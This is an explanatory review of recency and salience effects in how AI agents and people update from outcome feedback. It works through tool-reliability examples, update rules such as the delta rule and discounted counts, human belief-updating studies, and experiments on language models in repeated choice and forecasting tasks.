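# Recency and Salience Effects in How AI Agents Update from Feedback in Context

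## How an agent's record of outcomes shapes its next choice

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps and sees the results of its actions. For example, it may query a database, get an error message, and use that message to choose its next step. The results accumulate in the text the model reads, so each choice can draw on everything that has happened in the task so far. Researchers have asked whether agents weigh this evidence well, and in particular whether they give too much weight to the latest or most dramatic outcome.

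Suppose an agent has called a currency converter 21 times, with 20 successes and one failure. It must now decide whether to call that converter again or switch to another that works 90% of the time. The failure seems more likely to happen again if it came on the most recent call than if it came on the first, even though the totals are the same. Whether the agent should treat the two cases differently depends on what causes the failures.

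### What the model reads

The 21 calls change only the prompt, the text that the model inside the agent reads before it writes. They do not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. *In-context learning* is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the prompt alone.

The *harness* is the software that carries out the model's actions and writes the results into the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. The agent's *track record*, meaning its own past actions and their outcomes as shown to it, therefore normally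 appears in chronological order, with the latest outcome nearest to where the model starts to write. Because the most recent outcome is also the nearest in the text, researchers cannot separate the effects of recency and position by observing ordinary agent runs.

Laboratory experiments give the model a much barer record. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) cast the model as a space explorer choosing between two planets in search of gold. They list the history in the prompt, one trial per line (Planet X, 100 gold coins; Planet X, nothing; Planet Y, nothing), and ask where to go next. The model may answer with a single letter.

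A real agent's record can also be incomplete. A model can take in only so much text at once, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Anthropic's *Context editing*, a page of developer documentation, describes a setting that replaces tool results with placeholder text, starting with the oldest. By default the calls remain, so the model can read that it used the converter early on but not how the call went. Suppose that only the last five of the 21 results survive and that the failure is among them. Four successes and one failure make a much worse record than twenty and one, so even a model that counted perfectly would rate the converter lower, and the recency effect in the agent's behaviour would come from its harness.

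### When a late failure deserves more weight

An agent overweights an outcome if the outcome moves its estimate further than the evidence warrants. Showing this requires a benchmark for how far the estimate should move, and that benchmark depends on the setting.

In the simplest case, the setting is *stationary*, meaning the chances of success do not change over time, and the outcomes are independent of one another. Their order then carries no information. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain this property, called exchangeability, as the requirement that predictions stay the same however the observations are ordered. The requirement is appropriate when order is known to be irrelevant, for instance because the designers of a medical trial have ruled out any dependence on it. A learner that follows Bayes' rule then needs only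 the number of outcomes and the number of successes, as Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They add that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads its input as a sequence with positions, so it has access to the order whether or not the order means anything.

Independence matters as much as a constant success rate. A web service that goes down for an hour at a time may have the same failure rate every year, but one failed call is still a good reason to expect another. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model chooses between two tools using a log of their past runs. In half of the test cases, the log includes a sentence saying that there have been no outages and that failures are independent one-off events. In the other half, it gives only the counts. Nakayashiki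 treats a switch to the less reliable tool after one failure as a clear error only when that sentence is included, because without it an agent can reasonably take a recent failure as a sign of a current fault. The logs cover between 180 and 365 runs per tool, so if failures are independent, one more should barely change a tool's estimated success rate. For a tool with 162 successes in 180 runs, the rate drops by about half a percentage point.

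Many settings change over time. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, distinguish gradual drift from abrupt shifts at unknown moments, and they describe learning methods that give older data less weight or discard it. An agent that knows its setting can calculate how much less weight to give. Suppose a working converter succeeds 95 times in 100 and has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking permanently before each call. If the first twenty calls succeed, the converter was still working at call 20. A failure on call 21 is then either bad luck (probability 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495) or a breakdown (0.01). The chance that it has broken is therefore about 17 per cent, and the chance that the next call works falls from 0.94 to 0.78. If the failure had come first, the twenty later successes would have shown that it was not a breakdown. An agent in this setting would therefore be wrong to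 ignore the order of outcomes.

The tools that agents use in practice seem closer to the case where quality changes over time. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) collected 5,172 tools from four platforms and found serious flaws, such as broken links or missing authentication, in more than half. Chen and Liao propose a small program outside the language model that ranks tools by past performance. It multiplies the weight of old results by 0.95 at each update because, they argue, equal weighting adapts too slowly when a tool's quality shifts. One of the rules they compared it with permanently bans a tool after a single failure. When 30 per cent of tools were set to fail, the banning rule picked a broken tool in only 1.9 per cent of steps, against 2.9 per cent for the discounting program, but it completed slightly fewer requests. It avoided faults so well because broken tools in that simulation stayed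 broken. If failures were independent accidents, the same rule would eventually ban every tool the agent relied on.

### Two update rules

The *delta rule* keeps one number, Q, the current estimate of the tool's reliability. After an outcome r, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, Q becomes

Q + a(r − Q).

The term in brackets is the gap between the actual outcome and the expected one. The *learning rate*, a, is the fraction of that gap by which the estimate moves. With a = 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.95 to 0.855. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) modelled how people judge an automated aid from its record. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, they write the rule as a weighted average of past outcomes, where an outcome k steps back has the weight a(1 − a)^k, with k = 0 for the latest. At a = 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.1 and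 an outcome twenty steps earlier has a weight of about 0.012, roughly an eighth as much.

Any fixed learning rate trades accuracy in stable periods against speed of adjustment after a change. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, illustrate this with an invented stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. At a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate is excellent before the jump but lags for days afterwards; ignoring random noise, it is still more than $3 too low on the fifth day. A higher rate catches up quickly but makes larger errors whenever the price is stable. *Learning to Act*, a chapter of an AI textbook, explains that an estimate with a constant rate never settles on the average of a variable quantity, but can follow changes in that average. An ideal learner would vary the rate, keeping it low in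 stable periods and raising it after a change.

The *discounted count* keeps a count of successes and a count of failures. Before adding each new outcome, it multiplies both counts by the *discount factor*, g, which lies between 0 and 1. The estimated chance of success is the success count divided by the sum of the two counts. At g = 1, old outcomes keep their full weight and the rule is ordinary counting. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to describe how language models predict coin flips, and found that the best-fitting discount factor differed widely from model to model.

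The discounted count can be rewritten as Q + (1/N)(r − Q), where N is the sum of the two counts after a new outcome. This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1/N. At g = 1, N grows by one each time and the learning rate shrinks towards zero; Wilson and colleagues also show that plain averaging is a delta rule with a decaying learning rate. For g below 1, N levels off at 1/(1 − g), so the learning rate settles at 1 − g. A discount factor of 0.9 thus corresponds roughly to a learning rate of 0.1 and gives the learner an effective memory of about ten outcomes, however long the record grows.

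### The 21 calls, worked through

A learner with no prior opinion of the converter can start its counts of successes and failures at 1 each, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.5 before the first call. If each outcome then adds 1 to its count, twenty successes and one failure bring the counts to 21 and 2 and the estimate to 21/23, or 0.913, regardless of when the failure occurred. This is lower than the raw proportion of 20/21, or 0.952, because the starting counts pull the estimate towards 0.5.

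With g = 0.9, the order of outcomes affects the estimate. After twenty successes in a row, the success count is 8.906 and the failure count is 0.122. When call 21 fails, the rule multiplies both counts by 0.9, giving 8.015 and 0.109, and then adds 1 to the failures, so the estimate is 8.015/9.125, or 0.878. If the failure comes first, the twenty successes that follow reduce the failure count to 0.231, and the estimate ends at 0.975.

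| Discount factor | Failure on the last call | Failure on the first call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 0.9 | 0.878 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

At g = 0.5, the latest outcome makes up half of the evidence the learner retains, so if one failure follows twenty successes, the learner estimates that the converter works only about half the time.

If the setting is stationary and the failures are independent, 0.913 is the right estimate and the other figures in the table are wrong. A learner that discounts old outcomes underrates a tool that has just failed and overrates one that failed long ago. These errors can change which tool it chooses. If a rival tool works 90% of the time, a learner that counts all outcomes equally keeps the converter, but one with a discount factor of 0.9 drops it if the failure came last.

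An agent usually sees results only for the tool it uses, so dropping a tool can make permanent an error that further use would soon have corrected. At g = 0.5, one new success would raise the estimate for the dropped tool from 0.500 to 0.750, and a second would raise it to 0.875, but an agent that has switched to the rival never sees those successes.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

A *recency effect* occurs when an agent gives a later outcome more weight than an earlier one with the same content. The middle row of the table is an example. The term doesn't imply an error, since an agent in a changing setting should give recent outcomes somewhat more weight.

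*Order sensitivity* is a broader term for any change in the answer when the same items appear in a different order, whichever position has more influence. For example, an agent is order-sensitive if it distrusts the converter more when the failure comes first in the list than when it comes last, which is the reverse of a recency effect.

A *salience effect* occurs when an outcome counts for more than its evidence warrants because it is large, rare, vivid or strongly worded. For example, an agent might lower its estimate of the converter's reliability further when the usual error appears in capitals with a row of exclamation marks than when the same error appears in lower case. A large loss, however, can rightly change the agent's choice without changing its estimate. If a failed conversion costs fifty times what a successful one earns, a converter with a reliability of 0.913 loses money on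 average, and an agent that learns the cost from one failure is right to stop using it.

*Outcome bias*, a term Nakayashiki takes from research on human decisions, means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Suppose the agent picks the converter because it succeeded in all twenty previous calls. The call fails, and the agent records the choice as a mistake, even though it was sound given that record. An agent could make this error and still have an accurate estimate of the converter's reliability.

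### Stubborn choices and moving estimates

An agent's choices are an imperfect guide to the estimates behind them. Suppose an agent follows the delta rule with a = 0.1, starts with an estimate of 0.95 for its current tool, and always takes the tool with the higher estimate. If it estimates that the rival tool works nine times in ten, it switches after one failure. If it estimates that the rival works six times in ten, it stays through four failures in a row, which lower its estimate for the current tool to 0.62, and switches after the fifth. An observer who recorded only the *lose-shift rate*, how often an agent changes its choice right after a loss, would judge the same learner to be oversensitive to failure in the first case and unresponsive to it in the second.

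Wang and colleagues attribute stubborn behaviour in their planet game to low learning rates and a choice rule so strict that the models nearly always pick the planet with the higher estimated value. Each outcome shifted the estimates a little, but not enough to make the models switch. This is different from *perseveration*, the continued choice of an option after it has stopped being the best one. To establish perseveration, an experimenter has to know which option was best at the time. It also helps to observe more than the choice. Gupta and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to "heads" or "tails" as the next word, which let them track small changes that a one-letter answer would hide.

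Agents sometimes repeat an action without relying on any estimate of how well it works. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small language models just after a tool call has failed. When the models always wrote their most probable next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases once the failure was on record, and in none before. The failed call was now part of the prompt, and language models have a strong tendency to copy text from their prompt. Deleting the failed attempt does not help, because it restores the prompt that led to the call.

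## How people weight recent and dramatic outcomes

Evidence from some settings, but not all, supports the common assumption that human forecasters give too much weight to the latest and most dramatic result. Where the assumption holds, an AI agent that drops a good tool after one failure is making a familiar human mistake. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people often react too little to new information in standard laboratory tasks.

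### Judging one report at a time

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed an influential explanation of recency called the belief-adjustment model. A person starts with a belief, such as a 0.5 probability that a supplier is reliable, and adjusts it whenever a new report arrives. Good news raises the belief by a share of its distance from certainty, and bad news lowers it by a share of its current value. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that, as a result, the same contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

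Suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.5, and each good report moves the belief halfway to 1 while each bad report moves it halfway to 0. Good news followed by bad takes the belief to 0.75 and then down to 0.375. Bad news followed by good takes it to 0.25 and then up to 0.625. The person ends up doubtful or hopeful depending on which report came last. When all reports are equally strong, as here, this is the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5. The recency effect comes from moving a single running estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new report, and it doesn't require any special attention to the latest one.

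The order of the reports doesn't matter when they all point the same way. For example, if one favourable report closes half of the remaining gap and another closes a fifth, the belief reaches 0.8 in either order. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) lists strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence among the model's predictions.

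How much people favour recent reports also depends on when they have to state a belief. People who must state one after every report have to keep a running estimate, while those who answer only at the end can weigh the reports together and, in a short, simple series, may even favour the first. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes four auditing experiments. In one of them, order mattered only when people judged step by step.

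Training and experience do not reliably remove the effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency even after training meant to help people understand the task. The effect grew when the conflicting items were further apart in value. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* (Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts) found that the order of evidence swayed experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were swayed by what the client wanted.

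A second explanation is that people underweight their earlier beliefs, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In one form of Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the new odds is the logarithm of the old odds plus a term for the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a person draws eight coloured beads from a hidden box and multiplies the old log odds by 0.8 before adding the term for each new bead. The first bead then has 0.8 to the power of 7, or 21 per cent, of the weight of the last. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* derives a recency effect in this way, and two online studies with such beads found it. The same analysis shows that a person who exaggerates every bead equally but keeps the old belief at full weight has no recency effect, so large swings after each outcome are not enough to establish one.

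Averages can also make the effect look more common than it is. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had people guess which of two decks the computer had chosen, after seeing four cards one at a time. Earlier cards stayed on screen, so nobody had to remember them. In one version, 60% of the cards in each deck were that deck's main colour. After two cards favouring one deck and one favouring the other, average belief in the majority deck was about 9 percentage points lower if the conflicting card came last than if it came first or second. But most participants gave much the same answer in every order. A quarter to a third showed an order effect, and their beliefs were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last, often low enough to favour the wrong deck. One more card of the majority colour corrected this.

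Sarnoff excluded people who made basic errors in half or more of their decisions, so the proportion might differ in a less careful group. Even so, very few participants showed an effect close to the 9-point average.

### How professional forecasters respond to news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test for surveys of forecasters. It compares each revision of a forecast with the error that remains afterwards. If forecasters raise their forecast and the outcome tends to be higher still, they revised too little, and a regression of errors on revisions gives a positive coefficient. If the outcome tends to fall short of the raised forecast, they revised too much, and the coefficient is negative.

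Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that consensus forecasts, which average the answers of many forecasters, commonly adjust too slowly. For one measure of US inflation, when the consensus rose by one percentage point, inflation turned out on average about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to individual forecasters as well. It used 22 series from two surveys of professionals, covering variables such as growth, unemployment and interest rates, with some data going back to 1968. The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series, but the individual coefficient was negative in 14. For nominal GDP, the coefficient was 0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals, which means that the average forecast underreacted to news about GDP while the typical forecaster overreacted.

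Both can be true because forecasters have different information. Suppose growth is about to rise by 2 points, and each forecaster has a private clue that is right on average but very noisy. The best response is to move a quarter of the way towards the clue, but everyone moves three eighths of the way. A forecaster whose clue indicates a rise of 4 points raises the forecast by 1.5 points when the clue justified only 1. Across all forecasters, the noise cancels out and the average clue is 2. The consensus rises by only 0.75, leaving it 1.25 points too low, because no forecaster uses the others' clues.

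In this example, forecasters react to news 50 per cent more strongly than they should, which is about the average excess that Bordalo and colleagues estimated. However, individuals underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates. Errors in recording forecasts could also look like overreaction, because a forecast recorded too high inflates the revision and lowers the measured error. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at another, and still found overreaction.

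Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, asked people to predict computer-generated series. Because the researchers had set the statistical properties of each series, they could work out the best forecast, which is not possible with surveys. Participants overreacted most when a series had little persistence, meaning that a high value today was little help in predicting tomorrow's. Bordalo and colleagues found the same tendency among professionals. People seem to treat the latest value as more lasting than it is, and this causes the least error when values do last.

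Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters responded to news with frequent, small updates, while weaker ones tended to restate their first answer or make rare, large changes. This is a correlation, and small steps partly result from starting close to the right answer, so copying the habit would not necessarily make a poor forecaster good.

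### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a problem much like judging whether a currency converter has permanently broken. A computer drew balls from a mainly red bin but could switch permanently to a mainly blue one. After each ball, 40 participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the mix of colours in each bin, which ranged from 60:40 to 90:10, and the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2 to 20 per cent. Massey and Wu could use these figures to calculate the correct probability after each draw.

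A blue ball should have moved beliefs by about 6 percentage points when the colours were least informative and a switch was least likely, and by about 23 points at the other extreme. The typical participant moved by about 2 points in the first case and 12 in the second. People reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the shortfall was largest where the evidence for a change was strongest. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people respond to the ball they have just seen but adjust too little for the process that produced it. Their fitted model suggests that participants treated a 2 per cent chance of a switch as about 3.4 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance as about 10 per cent.

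*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) compared 12 such environments and found that practice led to clear improvement in some and almost none in others, depending largely on how consistent the feedback was.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the underlying state could not change. Their 500 participants saw one card and judged which of two decks it came from. When the decks were very different, participants changed their estimates too little, as in earlier studies. When the decks were nearly identical, they changed their estimates too much, treating the weakest evidence as about twice as informative as it was. This overreaction had not appeared in earlier experiments of this type because none had used decks in which the more common suit made up less than 60 per cent of the cards.

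The proposed explanation is that people can easily tell which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is, so they lean towards a moderate response, overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. Similarly, basketball fans estimating a team's chances during a hypothetical game overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, when a basket is much stronger evidence of who will win. Prices in sports betting and stock-option markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off. This excess disappeared close to the outcome, and in some cases reversed.

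One failure in a long record of independent outcomes is weak evidence about a tool's success rate, so these findings suggest that people would overreact to it. Their reaction may depend heavily on what they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and asked two kinds of question. People underreacted when they judged a hidden state, such as whether a company is sound, and overreacted when they revised a forecast of its next result. A person might therefore be too slow to conclude that the converter is broken and too quick to predict that the next call will fail.

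### Dramatic outcomes and memory

The best-known account of salience in human judgment is the *availability heuristic*. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. People recalled more of the famous names, and 80 of 99 participants wrongly judged that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. Fame carried no information about the count, so this is a fairly pure salience effect. However, the experiment tested remembered frequency, and participants did not make choices or learn from results.

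In *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience* (Ludvig, Madan and Spetch, 2014), people learned by trial and error that one option always paid 20 points, while another paid 40 or nothing with equal probability. A second pair of options had the same amounts as losses. The average payoffs within each pair were equal, yet people gambled more for gains than for losses. A win of 40 was the best outcome in the session and a loss of 40 the worst, so giving extra weight to both would make people more willing to gamble for gains and less willing to gamble for losses. Each extreme outcome came up on half of the gambles that offered it, so rarity cannot explain the result. In follow-up work, the same researchers found that people tended to recall the extreme outcomes first and to overestimate how often they had occurred.

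Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes need not be a defect. *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) starts from the fact that people have time to imagine only a few possible outcomes before they choose. For example, a gamble that earns 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 1,000 points otherwise has an average loss of about 9 points. Someone who imagines five outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities will miss the loss about 95 per cent of the time and accept the gamble.

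Lieder and colleagues show that when time is short, it is better to bring extreme outcomes to mind more often than they occur and then reduce their weight to compensate. With many imagined outcomes, the correction works almost perfectly. With only a few, the extremes keep too much influence, but the person's estimates vary much less than they would without the oversampling, and the person avoids more disasters. Because the argument depends on limited time, it doesn't justify overweighting a dramatic failure when someone can count every outcome in a written log.

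Attention may matter as well as memory. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model in which people cannot take in everything about a situation, so they build a simplified picture from whatever is most salient. The model predicts that people overreact when the environment is complex or the signals are noisy.

### Rare outcomes, described and experienced

Whether people overweight rare disasters depends on how they learn about them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. When people read the probabilities, 36 per cent chose the gamble. When they had to discover the probabilities by drawing sample outcomes from each option, 88 per cent did. People acted as if the rare bad result, a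 payoff of nothing, mattered less when they learned about it from experience. This difference is called the *description-experience gap*.

Part of the gap comes from luck in sampling. Participants typically made about 15 draws, or seven or eight per option. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance fails to appear in seven draws 48 per cent of the time, and people cannot give weight to an outcome they never saw. Recency may also contribute. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of each person's draws predicted 75 per cent of choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. However, *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* reported no significant difference in a similar comparison of early and late draws.

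In *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people make the same choice hundreds of times with feedback after each one. People still chose as if they underweighted rare outcomes, so small samples cannot fully explain the underweighting.

*Reliance on Small Samples, the Wavy Recency Effect, and Similarity-Based Learning* (Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev, 2015) describes a stranger pattern in such data. Immediately after a rare loss, people are often slightly more likely to choose the same option again. The loss then deters them more over the following trials, until the effect peaks and fades, which is why the paper calls the recency effect *wavy*. If people simply overweighted the latest result, the loss would deter them most on the very next trial and less on each trial after that.

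They explain this by supposing that people look for patterns. Before choosing, a person recalls earlier moments that followed a similar run of outcomes and considers what happened next. Suppose the person compares the last five outcomes, and a tool that nearly always works has just failed. The few similar moments also came right after a failure, and a success usually followed, so the person tries the tool again. After five more successes, the recent outcomes match those that came before the failure. The person remembers that the tool failed at this point last time and becomes wary.

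The lose-shift rate, which covers only the very next choice, can therefore miss much of what people learn from a rare event.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a past decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known. In one case, a surgeon went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients; the operation succeeded in some versions, and the patient died in others. Across five studies, students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the result was good. Those who were asked said that results should not affect such ratings, but results did affect their own.

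In ordinary life, an observer can reasonably think less of a surgeon's decision after a patient dies, because the death may be a sign that the surgeon overlooked something. Baron and Hershey gave observers all the relevant information, so the result was no longer a good reason to change their judgment of the decision. A test of outcome bias in an agent likewise has to show the agent everything that was known when it made the choice.

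### Comparing people with models fairly

Human behaviour varies so much with the task that how human a model looks can depend on which experiment it is compared with. The model and the people must therefore be given equally strong evidence. A model that overreacts to one failure in 200 independent runs resembles people judging nearly identical decks, but it would look unusually reactive compared with people judging very different decks, who react too little.

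Comparisons between people and language models must also match the question and the timing of answers. People can make opposite errors when asked "Is this tool broken?" and "Will the next call work?" If people state a belief after every outcome while a language model reads the whole log and answers once, the belief-adjustment model predicts a stronger recency effect in the people, even if both reason in the same way. An agent that chooses after every tool result is closer to the people who answer after every outcome.

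An agent's log also mixes description and experience. It lists individual outcomes, as experience does, but keeps them in writing, so the agent does not have to remember them. Sarnoff's participants, who could see all the earlier cards, are therefore a better comparison for an agent with a full log than people who have to rely on memory. If the harness has deleted old results, the human participants should not be able to see those results either.

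Researchers also need to compare individual people with individual models. A consensus of forecasters is slow to update partly because its members have different information. Repeated runs of one model on the same log all use the same information, so averaging them does not create that slowness. An average can also hide a minority with very large order effects, as it did in Sarnoff's experiment, so researchers need to report the spread across people and across models.

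## The view that models follow the latest outcome

According to this view, a language model choosing between two options mostly picks whichever would have given the higher payoff last time. This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1, so each new payoff replaces the previous estimate. An agent that worked this way would rate the currency converter as useless if its only failure came on call 21, after twenty successes, but as perfect if that failure came on any earlier call.

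Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. They had models and people play the same simple games and compared their choices round by round.

### Four games of 100 rounds

In each game, players chose between options A and B 100 times. They did not know the odds, but after every choice they saw what they had won and what the other option would have paid, so they could learn about an option without choosing it.

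In the first game, A always gave 0 points, while B gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 otherwise. The second game reversed the signs, so B usually took away 1 point and occasionally gave 10. In the third, A gave 6 points and B gave 8 in the same rounds, and both gave nothing in the other rounds. In the fourth, exactly one option gave points in each round, either 6 from A or 9 from B.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each played in two formats. In the chat format, earlier rounds stayed in the conversation as messages. In the list format, each new prompt listed every past choice and both payoffs. Each model played each game 40 times in each format, and 110 people played one game each.

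Horowitz and Plonsky compared the models' and people's choices with what simple rules would choose. On average across the four games, the models' choices matched the rule "pick whatever paid more last time" in 78 to 91% of rounds, depending on the model and format. People's choices matched it in 67%. A rule that picks the option with the better average so far matched only 51 to 67% of the models' choices, even though the list format gave the models all the information needed to calculate that average.

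### Why this rule resembles neglect of rare events

In the first game, B's average payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1 points, so A is slightly better. A player that always follows the last payoff still chooses B 90% of the time, because it does so after every round in which B paid 1 point. It reacts to every loss of 10 by choosing A, but only while that loss is the latest result, so its overall choice rate makes it seem to ignore the rare losses. Avoiding B for one round does not help, because the chance of another loss is still 10%.

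In the second game, B has the better average, at 0.1 points, but the same player chooses it only 10% of the time. People also tend to prefer B in the first game and A in the second, again underweighting the rare outcome. The table shows the percentage of the time each group chose B.

| Game | Pure follower | Gemini, list | Gemini, chat | GPT, list | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
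| 1: B usually +1, rarely −10 | 90 | 74 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 71 |
| 2: B usually −1, rarely +10 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 33 | 49 | 28 |
| 3: both pay together, B pays more | 75 | 96 | 67 | 77 | 59 | 91 |
| 4: only one pays, B pays more | 50 | 61 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 65 |

The figure of 75 for the third game assumes that the follower guesses when neither option gave a reward in the previous round, which happens in half the rounds.

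The first game is hard even for a player that counts perfectly. B ends up behind only if it loses at least ten times in 100 rounds, and in about 45% of games it loses fewer times. A perfect counter would therefore choose B often, but less often than the models, which chose it in 74 to 90% of rounds.

A player that often chooses B may be following the last payoff, or it may simply like the option that usually wins. The match rates help to separate the two. In the first game, someone who chose B at random in 71% of rounds would match the follower's choices 67% of the time. People also matched 67% of the time, so their choices show no overall tendency to follow the last payoff. If GPT-4o mini in the list format had chosen B at random at its usual rate, it would have matched 82% of the time, but it matched 98%.

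The fourth game gives the clearest result, because the last payoff always favours one option and random choice would match the follower only half the time. In the chat format, both models matched the follower in 100% of rounds. In the list format they matched it in 87 or 88%, and people in 58%. Following the last payoff earns an average of 3.75 points a round in this game, compared with 4.5 for always choosing B.

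The effect of rare events on the models also faded quickly. It was strong in the next round but had almost disappeared two rounds after the event. People showed the wavy recency effect, in which a rare event has its strongest influence only after a delay. Unlike any of the models, they were also more likely to switch after any surprise, even one that favoured the option they had just chosen. In the first game, people who had chosen A moved to B 58% of the time after seeing B lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it gain 1.

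Gemini in the list format is a partial exception. It chose the better option in 96% of rounds in the third game, and it improved steadily over the 100 rounds of both the third and fourth games. A player that remembers only one round cannot improve in the fourth game, so Gemini must have used some older results.

### Switching after a loss

In the chat format, GPT-4o mini's choices fit *win-stay lose-shift* better. This rule repeats a choice that has just produced a gain and otherwise switches, regardless of the other option's payoff. It matched 88% of the model's choices, compared with 78% for following the last payoff.

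Most of the difference comes from the second game, where win-stay lose-shift matched 92% of choices and following the last payoff matched 56%. In that game, option A never produces a gain and B rarely does, so a player using win-stay lose-shift switches after nearly every round and chooses B about 53% of the time. GPT-4o mini chose B 49% of the time. The model apparently ignored the payoff of the option it had not chosen, although the prompt included it.

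Both rules use only the last round, so this result still supports a very short memory. Win-stay lose-shift is also the more relevant rule for an agent that sees results only for the tool it calls. If such an agent behaved like GPT-4o mini, it would change tools after almost every failure.

### Forecasting the next value

Some studies of forecasting also find that models give recent values too much weight, though older values still have some influence. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model read 40 values of a computer-generated series and forecast the next two, then revised its forecasts as each new value arrived.

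Regressing the model's forecast errors on its revisions gave negative coefficients at every level of persistence, which means it revised too far. The coefficient was −0.456 when past values carried no information about the future and −0.260 when changes were permanent. People show the same pattern. However, the prompt asked for the expected change from the latest value, which may have drawn extra attention to that value.

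Gao and colleagues also gave the model twelve months of returns for large US companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. An extra 10 percentage points of return in the latest month raised the forecast by about 3.9 points. The same increase one month earlier raised it by 1.1 points, and eleven months earlier by about 0.25 points. The weights fall quickly for older months, but the model still used them rather than following only the latest one.

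Telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor slightly increased the weight on the latest month. A warning that described the bias reduced the weight from 0.394 to 0.234. Fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's parameters, removed the positive weight and made the overreaction in the computer-generated series statistically insignificant.

Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models may favour recent items because they predict the next word, and the latest part of a conversation usually matters most to what follows. If so, the fine-tuning results suggest that this tendency is learned and that training can change it, at least for one kind of forecast.

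Model size seems to matter as well. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) showed models similar series as charts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value almost correctly. Three models that the researchers classed as smaller, including the Gemini 1.5 Flash used by Horowitz and Plonsky, overestimated how much the latest value would persist. The larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead.

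### Trading on recent prices

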